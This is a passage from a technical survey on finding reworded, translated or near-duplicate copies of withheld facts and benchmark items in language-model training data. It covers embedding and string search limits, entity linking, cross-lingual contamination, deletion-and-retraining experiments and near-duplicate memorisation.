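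To check the judge, the team labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs in which both texts contained the same task. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the test problem was only a part or a special case of the corpus problem. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates in any category. These rates are rough because each category had only about 20 pairs.

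When copies are rare, even a low rate of wrong acceptances can produce more false alarms than copies. Suppose 1,000 passages reach the judge and 10 of them are copies. An error rate of 5.5% on the other 990 produces about 54 false alarms, which is tolerable because a person can read that many passages in an afternoon. Wrong rejections are more harmful because nobody looks at those passages again. A judge should rarely reject a sentence saying that Einstein died in Princeton, but it may well reject the one about the pathologist at Princeton Hospital unless its instructions specify how much inference is allowed.

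The search also found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzles, word for word, in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, one of the post-training datasets. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% in that stage of training, and Spiesberger and colleagues think these puzzles are the likely reason. An exact string search would have found the copies. The developers presumably never checked this dataset against this benchmark, an error they have since fixed.

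### What standard decontamination would have removed

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran several published decontamination methods on the duplicate pairs that they had confirmed. These are the shares that the main ones removed:

| Method | CodeForces pairs | MBPP pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's rule (shared 50-character string) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's rule (shared 13-gram) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
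| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash plus a 13-gram check | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The comparison slightly understates how many duplicates string rules can catch. Olmo 3's developers had already decontaminated their data before the search, which probably removed some of the duplicates that such rules would find.

It's also unfair because many of the pairs aren't rewordings. A training passage counted as a duplicate if learning to solve its problem would be enough to solve the test problem. For example, one MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. The same algorithm solves both, but the texts have almost nothing in common. Pairs with different problem statements but the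 same algorithm made up 63.2% of the CodeForces duplicates and 42.9% of a sample of the MBPP ones.

Even so, the string rules did badly on text they should have caught. Near-verbatim restatements made up 15.3% of the CodeForces pairs, but all the methods together removed only 10.87% of all pairs. Even if every pair they removed was near-verbatim, they still missed more than a quarter of that group.

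### Why programming problems are a poor stand-in for facts

The finding that 75.9% of CodeForces problems have duplicates can't be used to estimate how often withheld facts have residual copies. Two programming problems can share a solution, but facts have no equivalent of this. A sentence about where Niels Bohr died is not a copy of the fact about Einstein, however similar the two sentences are. Only near-verbatim restatements, paraphrases and translations into another human language have a counterpart among facts, and together they make up 26.8% of the CodeForces pairs and 22.5% of the MBPP sample. Beginners' exercises also recur in many tutorials, whereas a filter has already removed most copies of a withheld fact.

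The same difference affects what a model learns from a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on rewritten versions of half of the MuSR mysteries, and its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, about as much as with exact copies. When they trained it on the corpus passages with the highest cosine similarity to the mysteries, none of which were duplicates, accuracy stayed between 65% and 69%. This is good evidence that the judging step matters, since closeness in embedding space did almost nothing by itself. But training on the rewritten versions raised accuracy just as much on the other half of the mysteries, because the model had learned to solve this type of puzzle. Learning a fact, such as where Einstein died, doesn't help a model answer a question about a different fact, such as where Bohr died.

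### What a 1% sample misses

If the pretraining corpus holds a single residual copy, a random 1% sample contains it with a probability of 1%. With n copies, the arithmetic is the same as for infini-gram's shortcut with common words. If the sample includes each copy independently, the probability that it contains at least one is

1 − 0.99^n

which gives:

| Copies in the corpus | Chance that the sample contains any |
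|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 40 | 33% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

These figures assume that the encoder and the judge make no mistakes. If they find only half of the copies in the sample, the chance of finding at least one of 100 copies drops from 63% to

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

The sample is even less likely to contain a copy if the copies are clustered in a few documents. If the 100 copies are in ten documents and the sample draws whole documents, the chance that it contains any is about 10%.

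Spiesberger and colleagues wanted to know whether test questions were common, and a 1% sample is enough to show that. But such a sample is nearly useless for showing that a fact is absent, unless the fact, if present, would have hundreds of copies. Their search of the post-training data doesn't have this problem because they embedded all of it.

### A clause inside a long chunk

Embedding the entire corpus would remove the sampling problem, but the encoder would still have to notice the fact. Suppose a chunk of the New Jersey travel guide has 20 sentences, and one of them says that Einstein died in Princeton. Think of each sentence as an arrow of length 1 and of the chunk's embedding as their average. Let the Einstein sentence point in exactly the same direction as the query, and let the other 19 all point at a right angle to it. The cosine similarity between the query and the chunk is then

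1 ÷ √(1² + 19²) ≈ 0.05

so the chunk looks almost unrelated to the query. If the chunk had only two sentences, the similarity would be 0.71. Real sentences don't line up this neatly and encoders do more than average, so the effect is usually milder.

In *Lost in a Single Vector*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of detail with tests that hide a short piece of information in a long document. At 4,000 tokens, a single embedding of the whole document worked as well as embedding it in pieces. At 32,000 tokens, the single embedding ranked the right document first only 8% of the time, compared with more than 64% when they embedded pieces of 512 or 1,024 tokens separately and averaged the results. Averaging is therefore only part of the problem, and the encoder also seems to lose details when it reads a long text in one go. The chunks in the Olmo 3 search probably lost less detail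 this way, because they had at most 2,048 tokens, well below the lengths at which accuracy dropped.

Encoders have problems with short texts too. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested encoders on individual facts. They turned triples into questions such as "Where was James Paul Maher born?" and varied the documents one feature at a time. The encoders gave higher scores to documents that were short, had the fact near the beginning, repeated the name, or spelled it as in the question.

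They then combined these preferences in a deliberately hard test. One document contained the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. The other repeated the subject's name and added a sentence about the subject that didn't answer the question. The best system chose the document with the answer in 8% of 250 cases, and most did so in less than 3%.

A real search is easier in one way, because the copy only has to rank in the top 100. But for a famous subject, the corpus is full of documents like the second one. Thousands of pages mention Einstein in every paragraph but never mention where he died, and many could rank above the travel guide. Using chunks of a few sentences can reduce the problem, but it requires computing and storing many more embeddings. Very short chunks also separate a statement from the sentence that names the person it is about.

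### Rare names

Embeddings are also unreliable with unusual names. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) compared BM25 with DPR, an early embedding-based search system, on simple questions about facts from Wikidata. BM25 did much better. DPR had learned to represent common names well but struggled to tell rarer ones apart. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) reports that DPR had the answer in its top 20 passages for 56.6% of the questions, BM25 for 70.8%, and a combination of the two for 73.3%.

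Newer encoders are better, but they still miss details that a passage states explicitly. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) tested encoders with up to 8 billion parameters on about 3,000 image captions averaging only 31 tokens. All of them beat BM25 overall, but some captions that contained the query word for word ranked too low, and BM25 found these. On queries for a single object, person or place, BM25 did better than one small encoder 40% of the time and worse 28%. On queries with several conditions, the encoder did better 73% of the time and worse 7%.

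*With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) found that these misses fall consistently on particular subjects. It tested how often the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article came up when the query was about something related to it, such as a church when the query was about its architectural style. With Contriever, a widely used encoder, the right paragraph was among the top 50 of 800 only about 11% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Some subjects came up reliably and others almost never, and a simple program could predict which from the embeddings alone. Related subjects are harder to match than a plainly stated fact, but if an encoder consistently misses a particular name, rephrasing the query may not help. Searching for the name as a string takes milliseconds and doesn't have this weakness.

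### A theoretical limit

Weller and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every encoder that uses one embedding per document. Take n documents, and require that for every possible set of k documents, some query ranks exactly those k at the top. Require also that the lowest similarity inside the set exceeds the highest one outside it by at least 2γ. The number of values in each embedding, d, must then satisfy

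d ≥ log C(n, k) ÷ log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The proof is a packing argument. Queries that return different sets must be at least 2γ apart, and a space with d dimensions has room for only so many points at that distance. For a billion documents and γ = 0.1, sets of 1,000 require at least 6,177 values. The largest embeddings in research use have about 4,096.

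The theorem is about returning every possible combination of documents. A search for one residual copy has k = 1, so it needs only nine values by the same formula. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think an encoder couldn't rank a single copy first.

In practice, encoders do far worse than the theorem requires. Weller and colleagues repeated their test of who likes what with 50,000 documents, and the embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into the top 100. They attribute this to the size of the embeddings. But embeddings with 12 values are enough in principle for the 46-document version, and the models couldn't solve that either, so there must be another cause as well. It may be the same dilution as in the travel guide, because each document lists up to 50 likes and each question is about only one.

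BM25 was nearly perfect on this test because the question and the document used the same word. When the team replaced the words in the 46 documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for one of the stronger encoders. Copies of a withheld fact may use familiar or unfamiliar wording, so it makes sense to run both BM25 and an embedding search and give the judge the top results of each.

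### Biblical quotations as a test with known answers

Early Christian writings can be used to measure search recall on reworded text, because their writers constantly quoted, paraphrased and alluded to the Bible, and scholars have long indexed which verse each passage draws on. *From Transcription to Semantic Corpus Analysis* (de la Selle, 2026) compares an n-gram tool, Passim, with several encoders on 1,189 such sentences from Augustine's *De Trinitate*. For each sentence, the task was to find the right verse among the 37,227 in a Latin Bible.

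| Method | Right verse ranked first | Right verse in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Passim, default settings | 6% | – |
| Passim, tuned | 25% | – |
| LaBSE, a general multilingual encoder | 30% | 41% |
| Multilingual E5, another general encoder | 37% | 50% |
| Latin encoder adapted to *De Trinitate* | 61% | 75% |

By default, Passim requires a run of 25 identical words, and it detected only 6% of the sentences that reuse a Bible verse. Shortening the run to five words raised this to 44%, but half of the sentences it then flagged contained no biblical reuse.

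The two general encoders beat the tuned n-gram tool by only 5 and 12 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from an encoder built for Latin and then trained on the work's own unlabelled sentences. This training took less than a minute on a laptop. Searching for a withheld fact from a specialised field might need a similarly trained encoder, since general encoders may have seen little of the field's vocabulary.

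Even the best encoder left the right verse out of its top ten for a quarter of the sentences, although it had only 37,227 verses to rank. The Olmo 3 search ranked about 9,000 times as many chunks, so far more of them could outrank a copy. However, a passage that states a fact outright should be easier to match than the biblical sentences, many of which are loose allusions.

de la Selle also simulated the mistakes of software that reads handwriting, by corrupting about 5% of the characters. The best encoder's rate of correct first results fell from 61% to 20%, and retraining it on the damaged text raised this only to 24%. Badly scanned documents in a pretraining corpus could therefore hide a fact from an embedding search as well as from a string search.

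## Searching across names, pronouns and languages

A biography might name Albert Einstein on one page, call him "he" for the next twenty, and then say, "He died in Princeton." String and embedding searches can both miss this sentence because the name is far away, and a Russian translation would be even harder to find with an English query. To find such copies, a searcher has to work out whom each passage is about and search in more than one language.

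### Linking names and pronouns to people

One name can refer to several people or places. "Einstein" can mean the physicist Albert Einstein or Alfred Einstein, a musicologist who wrote about Mozart, and several American towns are called Princeton. An *entity linking* program finds the names in a text and matches each one to an entry in a database, often Wikidata, a free catalogue that gives each entry a unique number. The program lists the possible entries for each name and compares the surrounding words with a short description of each entry. The musicologist should be the best match for "Einstein" in an essay on Mozart's letters.

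*Coreference resolution* groups the expressions in a document that refer to the same thing, such as "Albert Einstein", "the physicist" and "he". If the entity linker has identified one expression in a group, the others can take the same number.

*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) uses both methods, along with Wikipedia's hyperlinks, to index the mentions of more than 7 million entities in English Wikipedia. Human editors add the hyperlinks, so these are the most reliable evidence of what a name refers to. But Wikipedia's style guide recommends linking only the first mention in an article, so the other two methods have to find the rest.

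For each mention, their program scores the entities that it might refer to. A hyperlink gives a score of 1, and the entity linker supplies its own confidence between 0 and 1. Coreference takes more work because one group can contain several entities. Take "the hospital" in a group with the phrase "Princeton Hospital in New Jersey", where the linker has found both a hospital and a state. The program compares the wording of "the hospital" with each name:

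similarity = 2 × (length of the longest shared string) ÷ (combined length of the two)

"The hospital" and "Princeton Hospital" share a string of nine characters, counting the space and ignoring capitals, so their similarity is 2 × 9 ÷ (12 + 18) = 0.6. The longest string "The hospital" shares with "New Jersey" is one letter, so their similarity is 2 × 1 ÷ (12 + 10) ≈ 0.09. The program then multiplies each similarity by the name's own score and will normally choose the hospital.

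This doesn't work for pronouns, which have almost no letters in common with a name. For these, the program adds up each entity's scores across the whole group and converts the totals into shares. If a group supports Albert Einstein with a total of 2.9 and Alfred with 0.5, every "he" in it counts as Albert with a score of

e^2.9 ÷ (e^2.9 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.92

The program does all this before it cuts the articles into chunks, so a "he" in the last chunk can still get its number from a name in the first. A searcher can then search for every chunk that mentions both Einstein and Princeton, whatever words the chunk uses for them. But if the linker recognises no name in a group, the group gets no number, so a memoir that never names Einstein would stay out of the index.

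### How well the index works

Gottesman and colleagues compared their index with string search on 1,000 entities. The string searches looked for an entity's official name, with or without its Wikidata aliases and with or without matching capitalization. For each entity, Gemini 2.5 Flash read up to 100 chunks per method and judged whether each one referred to the entity. The index returned more correct chunks than string search for 66.7% to 80.4% of the entities, depending on the string search used. At least 97% of the index's results were correct, even far down the list. For the string search that ignored capitalization and included aliases, this figure fell to 27%.

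The comparison provides little evidence about pronouns. Gemini was instructed to accept a chunk only if it contained the entity's name or a standard part of it, so a chunk that referred to the entity only as "he" was rejected. As expected under this rule, leaving coreference out of the index barely changed the results. The index's advantage seems to come mainly from short and ambiguous names. For example, it can distinguish uses of "Buffalo" that mean the city from those that mean its football team, the Buffalo Bills.

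String searches that included aliases did worse than searches for the official name alone, even though they return everything the plain search returns and more. The limit of 100 chunks probably explains this. Buffalo's alias "the Queen City" also fits other cities, and wrong hits push correct ones out of the sample. Aliases should still help in a search for a withheld fact, because requiring the second name, Princeton, removes most of the wrong hits, and a judge can read the rest.

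Gottesman and colleagues also checked 112 mentions from the index by hand and found three errors. In one, the program had linked the name of an outlaw, George Kilroy, to a science fiction story with a score of 0.91, so a link with a high score can still be wrong. They checked only mentions in the index, so the results don't show how many mentions it missed.

The index covers only Wikipedia, whose 3.6 billion tokens amount to about 0.06% of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus. Most web pages don't link names to Wikipedia articles, although the team found that entity linking still worked reasonably well without the hyperlinks. Compute is a bigger obstacle. Linking and coreference took five days on eight H100 GPUs. At that rate, Olmo 3's corpus would take more than 22 years on the same GPUs, about 45 times as long as embedding it. It would take much less compute to collect the documents that contain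 both "Einstein" and "Princeton" anywhere, and to resolve the pronouns only in those.

Pronoun-only copies may also matter less, because models may learn less from them. Gottesman and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters on the indexed text and asked them about facts in it. The number of chunks that mentioned both the subject and the answer predicted correct answers better than the subject's popularity did. Among facts with more than ten such chunks, those the model answered correctly had slightly more explicit names in their chunks, and the gap was widest above 1,000 chunks. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't cover the most relevant case, a withheld fact with a few remaining copies, because facts with ten chunks or fewer nearly always had explicit names, whether or not the model answered correctly.

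### Foreign text in English corpora

Ignoring other languages is risky even when a developer trains on an English corpus. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language classifier over six widely used English corpora and estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens. One of the six was C4, whose developers had already used a classifier to remove non-English pages. Non-English text made up less than 1% of each corpus, but even 0.1% of a corpus as large as Olmo 3's would be about 6 billion tokens.

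Blevins and Zettlemoyer also read 200 of the lines flagged as foreign from each corpus. Most contained only foreign text, and a few contained a phrase with its translation. In a corpus of stories, about a quarter of the flagged lines were really English, and many of these were dialogue. Since classifiers make such mistakes and people can't read everything, they think it is probably impossible to remove all foreign text from a large web corpus.

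Corpora in other languages can also contain some English. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) checked 5,000 lines from each of several supposedly single-language corpora. English made up at most 0.1% of the lines for nine of the languages but 1.54% for Swahili, probably because the Swahili text came from noisier websites.

Some pages contain both a sentence and its translation. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for these in the training data of PaLM, a Google model that could translate without deliberately being given translation examples. They labelled the language of every token, picked out passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages, and used the multilingual encoder LaBSE to match sentences with the same meaning. About 1.4% of the passages were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one sentence with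 its translation. They found more than 30 million translation pairs, a lower bound because they counted only pairs that included English. The amount varies between corpora, and *Just Go Parallel* (2025) reports that its own English-centred training data contained very little translated text.

Pages like these are a problem for filters that remove phrases and keep the rest of the page. Such a filter could remove "Einstein died in Princeton" and leave the French translation beside it.

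A more recent search shows how a page can be bilingual and still escape detection. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, examined 240 billion tokens of web text in English, French, German and Spanish. They estimated what share p of each document was in the second language and computed its entropy, a measure of how mixed the document is:

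H = −p log p − (1 − p) log (1 − p)

A language model checked a document if H, the entropy of its mix of languages, was above 0.1. With natural logarithms, H reaches 0.1 when the second language makes up about 2% of the document. A paragraph of French in a 200-page English book would fall below this threshold, as would a single French sentence in an English page of 200 sentences. About 2% of the corpus was bilingual, and 14% of that consisted of translations.

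Shao and colleagues then trained models without the bilingual pages. Translation quality fell by more than half, but the models' ability to answer a question in one language from a passage in another fell by only about 10%. Removing bilingual pages therefore doesn't stop models from using information across languages.

### Three ways to search another language

Translating the query is the least compute-intensive way to find copies in other languages, since a string search takes the same compute in any language. "Einstein" and "Princeton" are unchanged in most languages that use the Latin alphabet, so a search for the two names finds German and Spanish copies without translation. But the Latvian spelling is "Einšteins", and in other scripts foreign names are spelled by sound, often in more than one way. Oji and colleagues needed two spellings of Einstein's name for Persian alone. Chinese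 text may use simplified or traditional characters (爱因斯坦 or 愛因斯坦).

Grammar adds more variants. Russian names change their endings with grammatical case, so the Russian for "the death of Einstein" contains Эйнштейна instead of Эйнштейн. An engine that matches characters, such as infini-gram mini, can find both forms from a search for the shorter one, while an engine that matches whole tokens may not. For a famous person, Wikidata's list of names in many languages is a good starting point, but an obscure person may have no settled spelling outside their own language.

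A searcher can instead translate the corpus into English and then use any English method on it. In *CLIRudit* (2025), which tested search for scientific documents, BM25 on machine-translated documents was competitive with the best embedding models and beat many multilingual ones. Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) report in *MultiSynt/MT* that a translation model with 9 billion parameters produces about 1,000 tokens per second on one GPU. At that rate, a thousand GPUs would produce a trillion tokens in about 12 days, which is manageable for a large developer.

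Translation also rewords the text, so an exact search can still miss the fact. Rare names are especially hard to match because a translation program may spell the same name differently from one page to the next. Many pipelines also choose the translation model by the page's language label, and a wrong label can turn the text into nonsense. A page that mixes languages has no single correct label. *CommonLID* (2026), a test of language identification on web text, notes that some lines also have more than one valid label and that many rare languages have little test data.

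The last option is a multilingual encoder, which gives a sentence and its translation similar embeddings. An English query can find a Russian chunk without anyone having to list spellings or label languages. *Bridging Language Gaps* (Goworek and Özyiğit, 2025), a survey of cross-language search, describes a shift towards this method but names uneven data and differences between languages as persistent problems. The search is therefore likely to be weakest in languages with little training text. It can also miss one Russian sentence inside a long English chunk, just as it can miss the sentence about Einstein in the travel guide.

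For a well-known person, translated names are probably the best place to start, because searching for them takes few resources and a hit is easy to check. An embedding search can then look for passages with unexpected spellings or no name at all.

### Can a model learn from a translation?

It would be safe to ignore foreign copies if a model couldn't use them to answer English questions. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, tested this with benchmark questions. They translated the questions and answers of three tests into seven languages, trained models on one translation at a time until they had largely memorised it, and then gave them the English originals. These are the scores of Llama 3 8B on MMLU, the test of school and university subjects:

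| Language of the leaked questions | Score on the English test |
|---|---|
| None | 63.8% |
| English | 98.0% |
| Spanish | 80.6% |
| Italian | 79.9% |
| French | 79.2% |
| Chinese | 71.1% |
| Korean | 68.1% |
| Japanese | 66.2% |
| German | 65.3% |

Every translation raised the score, though the German one barely did. Results on a science test were mixed, and training on the Chinese or Korean version made Llama worse at it. Yao and colleagues suspect the translations were poor.

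They then tried three methods for detecting whether a model has memorised the English wording. Together, the methods flagged one of the 42 models trained on translations. One method uses a 5% significance threshold, which would be expected to flag about two models by chance.

In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) found the same effect with Arabic. Scores on the English MMLU rose in all four models they tested, from 57.7% to 69.0% for Mistral 7B but only from 55.3% to 58.1% for Qwen3 1.7B. A method that flags suspiciously confident predictions on the English questions did no better than chance.

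In both experiments, the researchers trained finished models further on the test questions. This is much stronger exposure than a few foreign-language pages among trillions of tokens, so the gains are weak evidence of how much a model would learn from a stray translation. Whether a model carries a fact from English into Persian after ordinary pretraining is a separate question that requires retraining experiments.

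### Machine-translated training corpora

Most languages have far less web text than English, so developers increasingly add machine-translated text. Idahl and colleagues translated 155 million English web documents into 36 languages, producing about 4.8 trillion tokens. They used one set of translation models for all 36 languages, a second for 16 of them and a third for five, so the released corpus can contain up to 57 translations of a single English page.

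Suppose a developer deletes an English obituary because it says that Einstein died in Princeton, then adds this corpus to teach the model other languages. If the obituary was one of the 155 million documents, the fact would return in dozens of translations, and an English keyword filter would miss many of them. This is an inference from how the corpus works, and Idahl and colleagues didn't test it.

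Something similar has probably happened with benchmark questions. To find out whether leaked questions explained their models' good scores, Idahl and colleagues ran n-gram decontamination on the English documents, which flagged 34,969. They used the cleaned English text only for a comparison experiment and left the released corpus unchanged because they considered the risk low. Translations of the flagged documents should therefore still be in the released corpus.

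A developer can avoid the problem if the corpus records where each translation came from. In this one, every translation carries the identifier of its English source page, so the developer can save the identifiers of deleted pages and remove the matching translations. This won't catch a translated reprint of the obituary, because the reprint was a different web page with its own identifier. The identifiers can also get lost. Idahl and colleagues expect future web crawls to take in their translations, and a copy on an ordinary website may not include the identifier.

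Translation can also bring a fact back into English. Idahl and colleagues mention FineTranslations, a 2026 dataset of web pages translated into English from more than 500 languages. A Russian memoir that got past an English filter could reappear there in English. An English filter or search would have a good chance of catching it, but only if the developer runs it again after adding the translations.

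## Experiments that delete passages and retrain

Retraining can give some idea of how many copies a search missed, which the search itself can't show. A researcher deletes every passage the search flagged, trains a new model from scratch on the remaining text, and checks whether the model still produces what was deleted. If it does, either the search missed some copies or the model can work out the text without having seen a copy. Each test requires training at least one more model, so these experiments use small models.

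### Why deleting a single copy shows little

This method comes from research on memorisation. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) trained many models on random subsets of a corpus and compared the models trained on a given passage with those that weren't. If the models trained on it predict the passage much better, it probably contains something that the other training text doesn't convey.

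The difference can be small for a passage that the model knows well, if the corpus also contains near-duplicates of it. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured this by training 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model further, each on a random half of 1,500 questions with answers. For any two of these records, they computed

influence of A on B = average loss on B without A − average loss on B with A

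where the loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. A thousand of the records were unique. The other 500 were 100 groups of five, and the answers within a group differed by only a token or two.

Training on a unique record lowered the loss on that record by 1.41 on average. When a record had five near-duplicate versions, training on one of them lowered its loss by only 0.50, because the model had already learned most of the answer from the others. Yet the models reproduced the duplicated answers far better, scoring 0.36 for overlap with the true answer on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 for unique records. Deleting one of the five versions and retraining would therefore change little, so the test is informative only if it removes the whole group.

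### Deleting every match

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, deleted matches from a whole pretraining corpus. (Ken Liu, the first author, is not the Liu who led the work on infini-gram.) They proceeded in four steps:

1. They trained a base model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They did this for four sizes, from 304 million to 2.8 billion parameters.
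2. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model the first 25, and checked whether it produced the other 25 exactly. This is their *completion test*. The smallest model completed 76,648 sequences and the largest 175,813.
3. They slid a 50-token window along the corpus and deleted the text in it wherever it shared an n-gram with any of the completed sequences.
4. They trained a new model of the same size from scratch on the remaining text and repeated the completion test.

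The third step relies on what Liu and colleagues call *n-gram membership*, which counts a sequence as a member of a corpus if at least one of its n-grams occurs there. With n = 50, only an exact copy of the whole sequence counts, while with n = 5, any five consecutive tokens from it are enough. After the deletion, none of the sequences is still a member, so a search for their n-grams would find nothing. They call the sequences that the new model still completes *lingering sequences*.

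| Model size | Completed before deletion | Still completed, n = 50 | n = 20 | n = 10 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 304 million | 76,648 | 47.9% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| 774 million | 116,270 | 40.1% | 9.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 1.6 billion | 151,598 | 40.1% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 175,813 | 40.7% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

After exact deletion, the models could still complete about 40% of the sequences. The completion test is strict, since one wrong token counts as a failure. Allowing up to five wrong tokens raises the share for the 1.6-billion-parameter model from 40% to 54% after exact deletion, but only from 1.1% to 1.4% after 5-gram deletion.

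Liu and colleagues then trained the 1.6-billion-parameter model five times on each of three filtered corpora. The number of lingering sequences hardly changed between runs, but the set of sequences did. After exact deletion, each run completed about 41% of the original sequences, but all five runs completed only 23% in common. When one retrained model fails to produce a text, another trained on the same data may still produce it, so a single failure is weak evidence that the copies are gone.

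### What the surviving sequences were

Many of the sequences that survived exact deletion appear on the web in slightly different versions. One is the start of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, preceded by a short introduction. Exact deletion removed the amendment only where it followed the same introduction and had the same punctuation. The corpus still contained it under the heading "Amendment VI", with a comma missing and "state" in lower case. An exact search for the 50 tokens would miss that copy too.

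To see where the survivors came from, Liu and colleagues picked six at random, two each for n = 50, 20 and 10, and searched the corpus for passages within 20 token edits of each. They found such passages for all six. They checked only six of tens of thousands of sequences because the search took a lot of computation, and none of the six were survivors of 5-gram deletion.

Twenty edits is also a generous limit for a 50-token passage. One survivor was part of a table giving the area of Raymond, Mississippi, and its neighbours were similar tables about a city in California and a town in Maine. Those tables can teach a model the layout, but they don't repeat any fact about Raymond.

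A model can even get a fact right this way. Another survivor gives the area of Wampsville, New York. The prompt contained the total area, 1.0 square mile, and the model had to continue with that area in square kilometres and then the land area, also 1.0 square mile. It needed only a unit conversion, the layout of the table and a guess that the village has almost no water.

As deletion became stricter, a larger share of the survivors were predictable patterns. After 5-gram deletion, they included the ten times table, a glossary's alphabetical index and a list of consecutive dates. Liu and colleagues checked this trend by giving the survivors to two other models, the original GPT-2 XL and one trained on a different part of the same web corpus. Both completed a larger share of the survivors as deletion became stricter, and a language-model judge classed more of them as patterns. Either model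 could have seen a famous passage in its own training data, so the comparison isn't perfect.

One completion that survived 5-gram deletion is harder to explain as a pattern. The prompt is a numbered list of US presidents with their terms of office, and it stops in the middle of John Adams's dates. The retrained model continued with Thomas Jefferson (1801–1809) and James Madison (1809–1817). It could infer the start of each term from the end of the previous one, but not the names or the length of each presidency. The model presumably learned those from text that worded the same facts differently, so a withheld fact could survive the deletion of every matching string.

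Deleting partial matches can work well when the text has predictable parts. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) examined 177 email addresses that models had started to reproduce after further training on text that contained no exact duplicates of them. The researchers deleted the passages in that text that contained the names in the addresses, then retrained. After retraining, only 10 of the addresses were still memorised. Email addresses often consist of a person's first name and surname, so the fragments to search for are fairly easy to guess.

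### Choosing n

A smaller n leaves fewer lingering sequences but removes more of the corpus. Exact deletion removed 0.05% of the tokens, 20-gram deletion 0.6%, 10-gram deletion 1.6% and 5-gram deletion 31%. Most of that 31% must have been unrelated text that shared a common phrase with one of the sequences. A model trained without almost a third of the corpus may also fail the completion test for other reasons, such as having learned less in general.

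The loss would be much smaller for one withheld fact, because Liu and colleagues deleted matches for up to 175,813 sequences at once, each with 46 different 5-grams. Deleting every match for one long passage might cause almost no loss, even with n = 5.

For a fact as short as the one about Einstein's death, however, even a 5-gram rule finds only exact copies. To catch "Einstein passed away in Princeton", the rule would have to match on the two words "in Princeton", and it would then delete every other passage that contains them.

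Liu (2025), in the slides *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, argues that the definition of a match should depend on the consequences people care about. For copyright, that might be whether a model reproduces an article's wording, whereas for a withheld fact, a reworded or translated statement matters as much as the original. Liu also dismisses comparing embeddings as requiring too much compute for trillions of tokens, but the search of Olmo 3's training data suggests that this is too pessimistic.

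The 40% is a share of sequences, not copies, so it doesn't show what share of copies a string search typically misses. A sequence can persist because of one missed copy or a thousand. Liu and colleagues also chose sequences that the base model had memorised. Models tend to memorise text that occurs often, and such text is likely to have slightly altered versions elsewhere. A sentence that appears on one obscure page would probably not have been included.

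The completion test also doesn't measure whether a model knows a fact. A model might know that Einstein died in Princeton but fail the test because it continues with "New Jersey" where the original passage gives the date. A model can also pass by completing an alphabetical index, which doesn't show any knowledge worth withholding. To find out whether the knowledge is gone, researchers need to delete statements of a fact, whatever their wording, and then ask the model about it.

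The experiment shows that deleting the known copies of a text and retraining doesn't always stop a model from producing it. This matters because researchers usually treat retraining without the unwanted data as the standard that unlearning methods that need less compute should match. Liu and colleagues also found that models can learn a text from altered copies that share no long n-gram with it.

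### How much a near-duplicate counts

The deletion experiment suggests that near-duplicates can be enough for a model to reproduce a passage, but it doesn't measure how much each one contributes. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured this by adding passages instead of deleting them. They generated 200 passages of 100 tokens and inserted a random half of them into a collection of public-domain books, each once in its original form and nine times with changes. They then trained existing models further on these books and tested how well the models' predictions revealed which of the 200 passages they had inserted.

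They then repeated the training with different numbers of exact copies, to find the number ν that had the same effect as the one original and nine altered versions. The value of one altered version, measured in exact copies, is

ρ = (ν − 1) ÷ 9

In one run with ten replaced tokens, ν was 6.36. This gives ρ = 5.36 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.60, so two such near-duplicates contributed more to memorisation than one exact copy. Across the four models tested, ρ was 0.60 to 0.65 with ten tokens replaced and still 0.13 to 0.19 with half the passage replaced.

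The replacements in those tests were words that fit the context. Shilov and colleagues also tried random ones, which usually turn the sentence into nonsense. These are the values of ρ for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters:

| Tokens replaced, out of 100 | Plausible replacements | Random replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 15 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

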